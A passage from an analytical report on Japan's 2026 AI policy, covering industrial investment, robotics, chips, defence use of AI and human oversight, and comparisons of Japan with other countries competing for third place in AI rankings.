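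AI falls into more than one of these groups. Japanese companies already sell chipmaking materials successfully and should need less help. Robot models are a much riskier investment, and AI for the armed forces may have only one domestic customer. If the government treated the whole field the same way, it could subsidise companies that would have invested anyway.

### How much money is there?

| Purpose | Sum | Period | Whose money | Status |
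|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model for robots and physical AI | 387.3 billion yen | Fiscal 2026 | Public | Budgeted |
| Supply chains for critical goods, including goods unrelated to AI | About 169.2 billion yen | Fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | Public | Budgeted |
| The same supply chain support | About 12.5 billion yen | Fiscal 2026 initial budget | Public | Budgeted |
| Vertical AI | 23.1 trillion yen | Up to fiscal 2040 | Public and private | Assumed |
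| Physical AI, especially robots | 10.5 trillion yen | Up to fiscal 2040 | Public and private | Assumed |
| Chips for physical AI systems | 68.0 trillion yen | Up to fiscal 2040 | Public and private | Assumed |

The last three sums come from a joint meeting of two government economic councils on 24 June 2026, and the draft plan repeats them without separating public from private money. They total 101.6 trillion yen, most of it for chips, or about 6.8 trillion yen a year if spread evenly over fiscal 2026 to 2040. The government also expects faster adoption of AI to raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points.

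Investment would have to grow quickly. The Cabinet Office cites a forecast that AI-related investment, for example in data centres, will triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. Planned spending on vertical and physical AI alone averages about 2.2 trillion yen a year. The figures may not count the same things, but they suggest that much of the planned spending would have to come in the 2030s.

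American companies spend far more. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about 220 billion dollars of capital spending for the year. At 155 yen to the dollar, that is about 34 trillion yen, or a third of what Japan hopes the state and companies will invest in all three areas by fiscal 2040. It is almost 90 times the fiscal 2026 budget for the robot model. The comparison is only rough, because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and other assets unrelated to AI, and Japan has other budgets for AI and chips.

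South Korea is a closer rival. Lee reports in *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three* that the government has approved an AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, which aims to put the country in the world's top three. South Korea's target therefore comes with a three-year plan, while Japan's investment figures run to fiscal 2040 and predate its goal.

### Robots, data and Japanese models

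The economy ministry runs the 387.3 billion yen project. The project has little time to meet its 2027 and 2029 targets, and it is too early to judge from fiscal 2026 spending whether it will succeed.

Companies would need to adapt the general model to particular industries, since a robot that lifts hospital patients needs different training from one that welds ships. In its May white paper, the LDP therefore asked the ministry for a second programme to help them do this.

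Robot data is harder to obtain than text because little of it is already online. The LDP proposed "data factories", where test robots would repeat tasks and record their movements. The government would also set common formats and standard contracts so that companies could combine their records. Simulations could add data cheaply, though robots trained this way may struggle with real objects that slip or bend.

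The Secretariat listed several existing forms of support. The government helps developers of robot models collect data from working robots and obtain computing power. It also helps developers of vertical AI obtain computing power and offers prize money for applications that address social problems.

The ministry's main programme for domestic generative AI is GENIAC. It has begun to support middleware, the software that prepares company data for AI. The LDP wanted GENIAC to choose the most promising middleware projects and give them more money for longer, then help them find customers through government purchasing. This would avoid spreading money thinly over many small trials, but a wrong choice would waste more of it.

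Factories will also have to change. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry pointed out that only three of the 223 factories that the World Economic Forum recognises for advanced use of digital technology are in Japan. The ministry plans centres where manufacturers can build databases and shared software. The government's AI robotics strategy, from March 2026, has separate plans for different industries.

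Robots can injure people, so they raise legal questions that chatbots mostly do not. The LDP asked the ministry to work out who would be liable for an accident, whether robots need registration or certification, and how insurance should work. Clear answers would help companies decide whether to buy robots and would protect anyone the robots hurt.

### Chips and computing power

The LDP's sales targets for chips made in Japan are 15 trillion yen in 2030 and 40 trillion in 2040. These are sales figures, so they are not comparable with the 68 trillion yen of assumed investment.

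The party wanted the government to protect Japan's strength in chipmaking equipment and materials, and to help companies design the chips they use. A robot maker may need a chip that uses little power and reacts quickly, which data-centre processors do not provide. Design software and equipment are expensive, so the party proposed that the state set up centres where companies could use them.

Rapidus, a government-backed company, is trying to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. It needs customers as well as a working factory, because running such a plant below capacity is very expensive. One member of the expert panel suggested that AI for the armed forces could create some of the demand Rapidus needs.

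For researchers, the education ministry is developing a successor to Fugaku, Japan's leading public supercomputer, and expanding shared computing. The draft plan also provides for data centres, better power and communications links, and networks that carry signals as light from end to end. These would help universities and small companies that cannot afford their own large computing systems.

### Automated driving

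Japan already has some driverless services at Level 4, meaning the vehicle needs no human driver under certain conditions. They run on limited routes with little traffic and use older systems with separate modules. The LDP thinks expanding into busy cities requires end-to-end AI, the single-model approach that Tesla and Wayve use.

Foreign companies could move ahead of Japanese ones in self-driving technology. Wayve expects to enter the Japanese market in fiscal 2027 with Level 2 systems, which still require the driver to pay attention, in cars from a Japanese manufacturer. The American company Waymo is collecting data for a driverless taxi service in Tokyo.

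The LDP asked the government to help Japanese developers obtain computing power and build a shared collection of driving data. Carmakers could then avoid paying separately to record the same roads. But they would have to share data with competitors, and a company with better data might prefer not to.

End-to-end AI is also hard to approve because engineers cannot easily see why it made a particular decision. The party proposed judging it by results, based on simulations and statistics from road tests. It wanted to use this work to influence the United Nations' vehicle safety rules. The party also wanted support for companies that buy, maintain and manage driverless vehicles, because a small rural taxi firm could not do this alone.

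The party expected the older systems to drive freight lorries on motorways and end-to-end AI to drive them on local roads. This would let Japan automate motorway driving before it solved the harder problem of local roads. The approach also matches the plan's emphasis on labour shortages, which are severe in freight transport.

### Why investors wait for demand

A panel member argued in August that Japan's main weakness in AI investment was its reluctance to build far ahead of demand. Investors abroad were funding every layer of the AI stack on the assumption that customers would come, but Japanese companies found it hard to invest on that scale without seeing the demand first.

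Such caution limits losses if demand falls short. But data centres, chip plants and skilled teams take years to build, so if a company waits until demand is certain, foreign suppliers may win the customers first.

The same problem came up at the panel's June meeting. According to the minutes, *総合的な国力から安全保障を考える有識者会議（第２回）議事要旨* (2026), one member said Japan was far behind the United States and China because it had no large internet companies around which an AI industry could grow. The member called uncertain demand the industry's biggest obstacle. Anthropic, by contrast, had found a large market for AI that writes computer code.

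Both members proposed steady defence orders as a remedy. The government would publish what it expected to buy over several years, and suppliers would plan their work from that. An order for an AI application would create demand for a model, the computing power it needs, and chips for the equipment that uses it. The June speaker named Rapidus as a possible maker of those chips. Companies could then use what they had learned to compete in civilian markets.

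Long-term orders would also help small companies borrow. Another panel member said banks could lend to a start-up once the government showed how much it would buy. The US government does this for some defence start-ups by promising to be their first customer. In Japan, the Ministry of Defense still orders very little from start-ups, which struggle with slow payments and strict security requirements.

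The defence market may be too small to support the whole chain. One panel member put Japan's spending on defence equipment at 0.9% of GDP in 2024, compared with 1.4% in Britain and 2.3% in the United States. Even if that share rose, the armed forces would need far fewer AI chips than a large cloud company. Defence orders look more useful for launching specialised products than for keeping an advanced chip factory at full capacity.

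The Ministry of Defense and the Self-Defense Forces are not ready as customers either. A member said in August that they were not used to handling data for AI. A supplier needs to know how the forces work to build a useful model, so an order alone would not be enough.

Civilian ministries could be customers too. The national plan says the government should create early demand by adopting AI first, which it can do through Gennai. Hospitals, local governments and infrastructure operators would be a larger and more varied market than defence. These buyers would help Japanese companies only if they bought Japanese products, and insisting on that might mean accepting a worse service.

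### The Indo-Pacific plan

Takaichi announced the revised free and open Indo-Pacific policy in a speech in Vietnam on 2 May 2026. Its first priority is AI and data. The policy still supports the rule of law and freedom of navigation, but puts more weight on helping countries become self-reliant and resilient.

In a memo for the June panel meeting, Kazuto Suzuki argued that this would appeal to developing countries because it supports their right to decide their own future. It would also give Japan more partners for supply chains and undersea cables. Another member wanted the government to explain more specifically how Japan would keep its communications, cloud services and AI running without the United States, and then help other countries do the same.

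The trusted AI ecosystem is the main AI project under this policy. A partner country could, for example, combine a local-language model with Japanese data centre equipment. The draft plan also includes open models, training, help with regulation, and technical standards that let different models work together. A centre in Tokyo would support individual projects.

This could give Japan influence without building the world's best general model. A government in Southeast Asia may care more about a reliable service in its own language than about a small difference in test scores. Japanese companies could also sell the cooling systems and power equipment they already make. The LDP wants them to take part in data centre projects in the United States, the Middle East and the rest of Asia.

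The plan is less clear about who would join and who would pay. The Secretariat's slides mention like-minded countries and developing countries, but name no members and give no budget. Partners may also prefer cheaper Chinese models or more capable American ones, which would leave Japan mainly supplying equipment to the ecosystem.

### Japan and the Genesis Mission

Japan is the first international partner in the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy project that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery. The Secretariat cited the partnership in August as an example of countries increasingly connecting science with security.

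The mission fits AI for Science, a part of Japan's own plan. Under that programme, the education ministry supports researchers who use AI and improves their access to data, computers and laboratories. It also wants AI agents to carry out linked stages of research, such as choosing an experiment and analysing the result. Japan's strong materials and chemical industries could benefit if such research produced new substances faster.

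Japanese and American leaders also agreed at a summit on 19 March 2026 to cooperate more closely on AI and other advanced technologies. Japan still lost access to Anthropic's two newest models in the June shutdown. Joint research may therefore help Japanese scientists without guaranteeing them access to the best American AI.

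## What part would AI play in Japan's defence?

AI would be a tool for the Self-Defense Forces in the two defence documents, while in the economic security part of the revision it is mainly an industry that Japan wants to build. The government wants AI to help commanders decide faster, run large numbers of unmanned vehicles and make up for a shortage of personnel.

Military orders could also support Japan's AI goal by helping Japanese AI companies grow, but the Ministry of Defense plans to start with foreign technology for its new command system.

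### AI and unmanned systems in the drafts

Kyodo News reported on 23 September 2026 that full use of AI would be central to strengthening Japan's defences. Sina's military news channel, summarising Kyodo's report, said the draft Defense Buildup Program also provided for buying more than 50,000 unmanned systems. The total alone is a poor measure of military strength, because an unmanned system can be anything from a small quadcopter to a large submarine.

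If Japan bought 50,000 drones over five years, it would receive about 10,000 a year. Ukraine announced that it made at least 2.3 million in 2024, according to March slides from Japan's Ministry of Defense. Many of these were cheap models that troops expected to lose, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that Japan's stock could run out quickly in a long war unless factories replaced it.

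The government presented its defence plans to a joint meeting of two LDP defence bodies on 11 November. Their key principle was "denial", which generally means deterring an attack by making it likely to fail. The government wants to convince possible invaders that they would suffer significant damage, as Jiji reported in *(Update) Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026).

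Japan's Ministry of Defense said in its August budget request for fiscal 2027 that, during an invasion by sea, unmanned systems would "absorb" enemy attacks and work with long-range missiles to stop ships early and far from Japan. Cheap drones would also shoot down enemy drones and could take part in counterstrikes. The ministry wants to make better use of unmanned systems than any other organisation in the world. This is more ambitious than the goal of ranking third in AI, since it would put Japan ahead of the United States and China.

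Japan's Ministry of Defense has already set aside 100.1 billion yen for unmanned systems in fiscal 2026 and aims to have SHIELD, a layered coastal defence, in place during fiscal 2027.

The November outline also called for Japan to vigorously pursue "intelligentised warfare", according to Shimbun Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. The Chinese military uses this term for war in which AI plays a central part. The outline mentioned Maven, an AI programme that American forces use for command and control. Akahata sees the emphasis on denial as another sign of closer military integration with the United States, which uses the same idea in its plans for the island chain facing China.

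### From sensor to decision

Before a unit can fire at a ship, a radar, satellite or drone has to detect it. Staff then compare the signal with other reports to work out what it is, a commander chooses a response, and the order goes to a unit with a suitable weapon. Each step takes time, especially if the ground, naval and air forces keep their information in separate systems.

AI could shorten several of these steps. The Defense Science and Technology Board, which advises the ministry, says in *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* (2026) that AI can combine reports from many sensors, predict what may happen next and suggest possible actions. The board considers it essential for the forces to combine information from every domain and act under a single command. Its report is not official policy, but the ministry's budget request follows similar reasoning.

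The ministry has requested funding for a decision support system for the Joint Operations Command, which directs operations across the forces. The system would analyse data, help select targets and show commanders the current situation. The ministry also wants an AI platform called "AI Orchestrator", a highly classified "sovereign cloud", and communications that keep working when an enemy tries to jam them. Without those communications, an AI system at headquarters could work from old information.

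Recent fighting involving Iran made the use of AI a more urgent matter for Japan's Defence Ministry. The ministry found that American forces had used AI to select targets and means of attack, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry concluded that the Self-Defense Forces must keep up with the speed of American decision-making, and planned to reflect this in the revised security documents.

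If American officers could choose a response in minutes while Japanese officers needed hours, Japan might have to delay a joint operation or accept American choices without checking them properly. Faster Japanese systems could therefore give Japan more independence within the alliance.

Speed also makes errors harder to catch. If AI mistakes a civilian ship for a warship, a fast network will send the mistake to every unit before anyone has much time to notice.

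### Fewer recruits

The shortage of personnel gives the ministry a reason to automate even where speed is unimportant. Applications to join the forces fell by about 40% between fiscal 2014 and fiscal 2024, and the number who joined fell by about 30%, to 9,724. About 5,620 people left early in fiscal 2024, more than half the number who joined.

The ministry expects the number of people aged 18 to 32, its main recruiting pool, to fall by another 30% by fiscal 2045. It also competes with other employers, who in 2024 had 3.7 vacancies for every high-school leaver looking for work.

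The staffing gaps are mainly in the lowest ranks, since the forces had filled more than 90% of posts for officers and for sergeants and similar ranks. Unmanned vehicles could do some of the dangerous or repetitive work now done by junior personnel, such as patrols. The ministry also wants to automate existing equipment and give more work to contractors.

But drones still need people to operate and repair them, and AI systems need data specialists whom private companies also want to hire. The forces would reduce their need for personnel most if one operator could control many vehicles, already an aim in the 2022 documents. If every drone needed its own pilot, buying 50,000 of them could make the personnel shortage worse.

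### The Defense AI Vision

The ministry published new guidelines, the Defense AI Vision, on 27 November 2026 to update its July 2024 policy. Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said the ministry would not hesitate to revise its policy after only two years because AI changes so quickly, as Jiji reported in *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov* (2026).

Under the 2024 policy, people would first identify a specific problem and then consider whether AI could help. The ministry keeps this approach but now also wants AI to change how the forces operate as a whole. It expects more use of AI agents and of physical AI, which the government also wants to invest in for economic reasons.

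日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026) describes seven areas of use:

- **Intelligence:** AI would compare radar tracks, satellite images, radio signals and public information, and pick out anything unusual.
- **Command:** It would present the situation, run simulations and organise possible courses of action.
- **Dangerous work:** Drones and robots would go into places that are unsafe for troops.
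- **Cyber defence:** AI would help protect networks, and the ministry would protect the AI itself.
- **Logistics:** It would forecast demand for supplies, repairs and transport.
- **Office work:** It would help with documents, translation and enquiries.
- **Training and international work:** It would support teaching and help people work together in several languages.

The ministry wants to protect AI models, data and connected outside services together, because an enemy could break into servers, alter the data used to train a model or plant misleading information in sources the model uses. It will also consider other ways to carry out missions if communications or AI fail.

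The 2024 list had a separate entry for detecting and identifying targets, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. The new list does not, although intelligence and command could both include this work. The change does not mean the ministry has given up using AI for targeting, since target selection is one purpose of the command system in its budget request.

The vision has five principles:

| Principle | What the ministry intends |
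|---|---|
| Humans hold judgement and responsibility | People set the AI's purpose and authority, supervise it and can intervene |
| Responsible use under laws and rules | Research and operations comply with international humanitarian law, other international law and Japanese law |
| Safety, reliability, transparency and accountability | The ministry tests AI before and during use, and can return to an earlier version |
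| Continuous and autonomous access to technology and data | The ministry can decide for itself when to update, stop or replace a system |
| Start from the mission, introduce quickly and improve | Military needs come first, and improvement continues after a system enters service |

### How much would people decide?

The defence ministry states that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". This is stronger than the wording of its 2024 policy, which required only that "human involvement must be ensured", as The Straits Times points out in *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026).

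The ministry also wants to move beyond having staff merely confirm what AI produces. People would instead define its purpose and limits, supervise it according to the use and the risk, and step in when necessary. This may be more effective than having a tired officer approve hundreds of suggestions, but it could also let a system take many actions without a person approving each one.

The vision leaves open which missions need close supervision and at what stage a person must be able to intervene, questions that matter most when there is very little time. 日本時事新聞 expects the answers to come from a later implementation plan and its main projects.

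If a ship detected 12 missiles 30 kilometres away, each flying at 900 kilometres an hour, they would arrive in two minutes. An officer who considered them one by one would have less than ten seconds for each, because interceptors also need time to reach their targets.

The officer could approve every shot, let the system fire unless someone stopped it, or authorise it in advance to fire at anything that met certain conditions. All three arrangements could count as human command and responsibility. In the third, people would choose the conditions but have little control during the attack.

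Staff usually have more time to choose targets for a counterstrike. The danger is that they accept a list because they trust the computer, a habit known as automation bias. The ministry plans to train users and supervisors to compare AI suggestions with other information and their own expertise. It also wants commanders to see, as far as possible, what information a suggestion is based on and how certain it is.

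Critics in Japan argued in September that military AI could lead to excessive use of force and breach the country's exclusively defensive policy, according to a Chinese report carried by Sina. The report is second-hand, and China has its own reasons to oppose Japan's military plans. But the concern is reasonable, because AI that misjudged an opponent's actions could lead Japan to strike too early or too hard.

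The ministry says AI will organise information while people make the final judgement about an opponent's intentions. It also repeats that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, which operate without human involvement. This position would still allow AI to choose targets for a person to approve, and it does not specify how carefully that person must check them.

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン* (2025) provides for classifying equipment that uses AI and then reviewing it on legal, policy and technical grounds. These guidelines cover research and development, so they are not enough for a commander to judge how much to rely on a finished system during a battle.

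International law adds little detail for now. Governments have failed to agree to start negotiating binding rules for autonomous weapons, although they will keep working on a text until 2028.

### Avoiding dependence on one supplier

The ministry applies the economic security idea of autonomy to its own systems. It wants to avoid relying too heavily on one technology, product or company, and to check whether it can take its data and specifications elsewhere when a contract ends. This should shorten the time it needs to switch to an alternative. Noriko Endo proposed using that switching time as a test for the whole country.

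Officials would compare foreign and domestic products on performance, safety and continuity of supply, rather than aiming to make everything in Japan. They would also consider the full cost of running and checking a system, as well as its purchase price.

The journalist 小島, in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか* (2026), thinks the aim of avoiding dependence will be hard to achieve because American companies are so dominant. 小島 suggests that the defence ministry accepts using American models but wants to be able to stop or replace them. To do this, it plans to keep enough expertise in Japan to evaluate AI, manage data and make improvements.

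Cooperation with the United States makes this harder. The ministry wants Japanese and American AI systems to work together, and the easiest way may be to buy the system that American forces already use. Common data standards would let different products exchange information, but they would not protect Japan against another US order like the one in June.

### Defence as a first customer

In its August budget request, the ministry adopted much of the expert panel's idea of steady defence orders for Japanese AI. It plans to lead research on technologies with both civilian and military uses, then be among the first to buy the resulting products and services.

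The clearest link between military spending and the AI goal is what the ministry calls "anchor tenancy". The term compares an early, dependable customer to the large shop whose rent helps make a new shopping centre possible. The ministry expects orders from such a customer to strengthen both defence and the economy and to secure Japan's autonomy and indispensability.

The ministry plans to use existing foreign technology to introduce the AI command system quickly, while strengthening Japanese technology. This is understandable if commanders need the system soon, but Japanese companies may miss one of the most valuable early orders. Once staff have learned a foreign system and connected it to other equipment, a Japanese replacement would have to be much better to justify switching.

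Japanese suppliers may find better opportunities in unmanned vehicles, logistics and office software, where the forces can try products on a small scale. Reporting on Japan's latest defence white paper in the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes, Robson and Kusumoto (2026) wrote that the government also intends to work more closely with technology companies and start-ups. But the vision's purchasing rules do not guarantee a preference for domestic products, so a Japanese company could still lose to a better foreign competitor.

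The forces also need to get better at buying AI, since the panel heard in August that they are inexperienced with AI data. The ministry's first task under the vision is to find out what data the forces have. Officials will record what each set contains, who manages it, where it is, how secret it is and how often it changes. They will then set common formats so that units can share data.

A supplier cannot build a useful tool for predicting aircraft faults, for example, if each base describes the same fault differently or if its engineers are not allowed to see the records. The ministry is therefore considering having engineers work directly with military units and adapt products to their needs. It also wants to stop staff from avoiding AI because they do not know whether the rules allow it.

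The ministry will put one senior official in charge of AI, data and digital systems. It intends to judge projects by results, such as better decisions, safer troops and less work for staff, not by the number of AI systems it introduces. The vision contains no project budgets or delivery dates, which the ministry has left to the implementation plan. Companies will need those details before they can treat the forces as a dependable customer.

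The government also reportedly plans to have the National Security Secretariat direct the use of AI across the ministries that deal with security. This could help them share information and agree on common requirements, giving Japanese developers a larger market than the Ministry of Defense alone would provide. It could also make several ministries dependent on the same product, so the Secretariat would need to keep alternatives available.

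## How far is Japan from third place in AI?

Japan ranks second in the world for industrial robots but fourteenth for private investment in AI companies. The goal that Jiji reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* has no official measure, so Japan's distance from third place depends on which measure is used.

The table compares Japan with the third-placed country on ten measures. The figures on robots in use come from *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. The rest come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

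| Measure | Japan's rank | Japan's figure | Third place | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | Below third | Fewer than 5 | South Korea, 5 | At least 1 model |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | 14th | $1.11 billion | United Kingdom, $5.90 billion | 5.3 times |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 10th | 56 | China, 161 | 2.9 times |
| Data centres, 2025 | 10th | 222 | United Kingdom, 523 | 2.4 times |
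| AI authors and inventors, 2025 (China not covered) | 15th | 6,280 | Germany, 48,520 | 7.7 times |
| AI patents per 100,000 people, 2024 | 5th | 4.3 | China, 7.0 | 1.6 times |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 3rd | 6.9% | Japan | None |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 2nd | 44,500 | United States, 34,200 | Japan is 30% ahead |
| Share of the world's industrial robots in use, 2024 | 2nd | 9.7% | United States and South Korea, 8.4% each | Japan is 1.3 points ahead |
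| Public use of AI, late 2025 | Outside the top 30 | At most 26.5% | Norway, 46.4% | About 20 points or more |

The United States and China are not the top two on every measure of AI. China has fewer data centres than Germany or the United Kingdom, and the United States ranked 24th for public use of AI in late 2025. Third place on those measures would be little evidence that Japan came "next after" the two leaders.

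### Models and computing power

Stanford takes its list of notable models from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects them by hand. A model can qualify by setting a new standard of performance, being historically important or attracting many citations.

The Korea Times (2026) reported that South Korea rose from fourth place to third in 2025, while Canada, France and the United Kingdom produced one notable model each. Stanford later raised its count of notable South Korean models from five to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. Five of the eight came from a state project that began in 2025. A government can therefore raise its country's rank quickly, and Japan might need only a few successful models to catch up.

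Japan may have had notable models even though it does not appear in Stanford's chart, because the chart covers only seven selected places, which account for at most 89 of the year's 95 models. But none of the 20 organisations Stanford lists as the leading producers is Japanese, so any one Japanese developer probably had no more than one notable model.

A count of models also does not show how good they are. Test scores, such as the index the LDP chose for its 2027 target, would be a better guide. The economy ministry's doubts about catching up in general-purpose AI suggest that Japan would score well below the leaders.

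Computing power is harder to compare. Stanford estimates that the world's total equals the power of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, but breaks this down by chip designer rather than by country. The number of data centres is a poor substitute because a small server hall counts the same as a huge AI facility.

The total has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. A country that merely doubled its computing power every year would have lost ground.

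### Money and people

The investment figures cover private funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They leave out government money and what large companies spend on their own AI, so they may understate Japan's effort.

The Japanese government's fiscal 2026 budget for a robot foundation model is about $2.5 billion at 155 yen to the dollar, more than twice the country's private AI investment in 2025. Together, the two would raise Japan only to about eighth, even without counting other governments' spending.

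Japan has investors willing to spend on AI. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, is one of the companies behind Stargate, a joint venture that plans to spend $100 billion to $500 billion on data centres in the United States, according to Stanford HAI. SoftBank may earn a return, but the spending builds American rather than Japanese capacity.

Japan looks weakest in its number of AI authors and inventors. India has eight times as many, and Singapore has slightly more with about a twentieth of Japan's population. Japan's figure may be too low, because the database counts people by visible work such as research papers and models. That could leave out engineers who publish in Japanese or whose work inside companies isn't public.

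Japan had no net gain or loss of AI specialists in 2025. The United States had the largest net gain, followed by the United Kingdom, and India had the largest net loss.

### Patents and papers

South Korea leads the world in AI patents per person, but Japan's goal concerns whole countries. Multiplying Stanford's rates by population gives about 7,400 patents for South Korea in 2024 and 5,300 for Japan. That puts South Korea third and Japan fourth, since all of Europe received about 3,900.

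Japan does better when measured by how often later patents cite its AI patents. It is already third on this measure, with 6.9% of citations from 2010 to 2024, behind the United States (51.9%) and China (29.8%) and ahead of South Korea (4.8%).

The long period favours countries that were inventing early, so the result may reflect Japan's past strength more than its current work. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country.

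Japan is less visible in leading research. It is not among the ten places in Stanford's chart of contributors to the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. Authors in the United States contributed to 46 of the papers, and authors in China to 41. Hong Kong, which Stanford lists separately, had 15, followed by Australia with 14. India, last in the chart, had four.

### Robots

Japan aims to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China, but it is already ahead of the United States in industrial robots. It has about 450,000 in use, more than any country except China, and it installed more than the United States did in 2024.

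China is far ahead of both. It installed 295,000 robots that year, 6.6 times as many as Japan, and its installations grew by 7% while Japan's fell by 4%.

Countries rank differently by robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. South Korea has 1,220, Singapore 818, Germany 449 and Japan 446. The IFR first put China at 567, ahead of Japan, but later put it at 166. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece, attributes the lower number to a newer, harmonised method and warns that density alone can mislead. China's density is low because its workforce is large, yet it has by far the most robots.

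### Who uses AI?

About 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, and the United States was 21st with 31.3%. Japan was catching up from a low position. According to Microsoft, Japan, South Korea and Thailand moved the most, partly because AI had improved in Asian languages.

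The comparison for companies is rougher because the data covers all of Asia-Pacific, not just Japan. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 82% of respondents in the region said their organisation used AI in at least one part of its business, up from 72% a year earlier but still the lowest share of the five regions. This only loosely supports the LDP's admission that Japanese companies have been slow to adopt AI.

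High use of AI helps companies learn what it is good for and gives developers customers, but it does not make a country a leading producer.

### How combined rankings work

A combined ranking turns many measures into one score. The best-known example is Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which covers 36 countries and groups 42 indicators under eight headings. Users can customise the comparison.

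AIgazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete* describes the calculation in the next edition. Stanford first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100, with the lowest country at 0 and the highest at 100:

Score = 100 × (country's figure − lowest figure) ÷ (highest figure − lowest figure)

It then takes a weighted average, in which more important indicators count for more.

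The method of converting raw figures into scores can matter as much as the weights. American private investment is so large that the United Kingdom would score 2.1 and Japan 0.4, assuming the lowest country had none. Japan would gain less than two points by investing five times as much. No country is so far ahead in patents per person, where Japan would score about 30 and the United Kingdom 4. If the two indicators had equal weight, Japan's lead in patents would far outweigh the United Kingdom's lead in investment.

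Japan came ninth in the 2025 edition with 16.04 points, while India was third with 21.59 and South Korea fourth with 17.24. A gain of just over 1.2 points could have lifted Japan to fourth, but reaching third would have taken more than 5.5. These scores come from AIgazine, a minor site, but its scores for the top five match those in Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China*.

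These rankings can also change when nothing has changed in the countries. Stanford's 2024 edition placed the United Kingdom third and India fourth for 2023, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). Outlook Business, using the next edition, lists them sixth and seventh for the same year. Stanford must have changed its data or method between editions. If Japan adopted this ranking as its official measure, it could gain or lose third place in the same way.

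### How the weights change the order

A small example with real figures shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of weights. It compares Japan with South Korea, the United Kingdom and India on notable models, private investment and robots installed. On each measure, the highest of the four countries scores 100 and the others score in proportion.

Both sets of weights give 30% to investment. The first favours frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, with 60% for notable models and 10% for robots. The second favours industrial use, with 10% for notable models and 60% for robots. Scores are in brackets.

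| | South Korea | United Kingdom | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 5 (100) | 1 (20) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Private investment, 2025 | $1.78 billion (30) | $5.90 billion (100) | $4.09 billion (69) | $1.11 billion (19) |
| Robots installed, 2024 | 30,600 (69) | 5,100 (11) | 9,100 (20) | 44,500 (100) |
| **Total with frontier weights** | **76** | **43** | **23** | **16** |
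| **Total with industrial weights** | **60** | **39** | **33** | **66** |

Japan moves from last place under the frontier weights to first under the industrial weights. Its score with the frontier weights is 60% × 0 + 30% × 19 + 10% × 100, or about 16. With the industrial weights, its robot score alone adds 60 points.

Two inputs are assumptions. Japan and India count as having no notable models because Stanford's chart does not list them. The United Kingdom is not among the ten largest robot markets, so it gets the same figure as Spain, which ranks tenth. One notable model would raise Japan's frontier score to 28, above India's but well below the United Kingdom's.

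Japan's lead under the industrial weights is fragile. If investment keeps its 30% weight, Japan overtakes South Korea only when robots make up at least 56% of the total. Using robot density instead of the number installed would reverse the result, with South Korea scoring 79 and Japan 28. Someone who wanted Japan to come third could probably find a reasonable-looking formula, and a rival government could probably find one that favored its own country.

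### The countries competing for third place

**South Korea** is the most direct rival because it also aims to be in the world's top three under its 2026–2028 action plan. Besides its notable models and patents, it has SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three leading makers of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. Public use of AI there rose by 4.8 percentage points during 2025, to 30.7%. Its main weakness is private investment, which was only $670 million more than Japan's.

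The **United Kingdom** has the strongest claim to third place on investment. It had 172 newly funded AI companies in 2025, more than China. According to Stanford HAI, the British government awarded $1.6 billion in AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, more than Germany and France combined. The UK has about 34,000 AI authors and inventors, and it tried to lead on AI safety by hosting the first international summit on the subject in 2023. But it produced only one notable model in 2025 and installs few robots.

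**France** attracted $4.36 billion of private investment, and 44% of its working-age population used AI in late 2025. Mistral AI, one of the few well-known model developers outside the United States and China, is based there. Competing with the leaders is hard even for Mistral, whose yearly revenue Stanford estimates at about $400 million, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI.

**India** holds third place in Stanford's combined ranking, partly because it has many AI specialists. Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Amazon plans to spend more than $35 billion there by 2030 on AI, logistics and other business. These investments will give India more computing power, but American companies will own much of it. Inventors in India received only 0.4% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024.

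**Canada** is strong in research for its size, with about 31,000 AI authors and inventors, and has $4.28 billion of private investment. But it has trouble keeping its specialists, and its net loss of them in 2025 was second only to India's.

The **United Arab Emirates** has publicly committed to becoming a global leader in AI and has invested in research centres such as the Technology Innovation Institute, according to Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*. Its population uses AI more than any other country's. But it has only about 3,000 AI authors and inventors, half as many as Japan.

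### How far ahead are the two leaders?

No country ranks third on every measure, so third place appears open. The countries below the two leaders are usually much closer to each other than to the leaders.

| Measure | United States | China | Best of the other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
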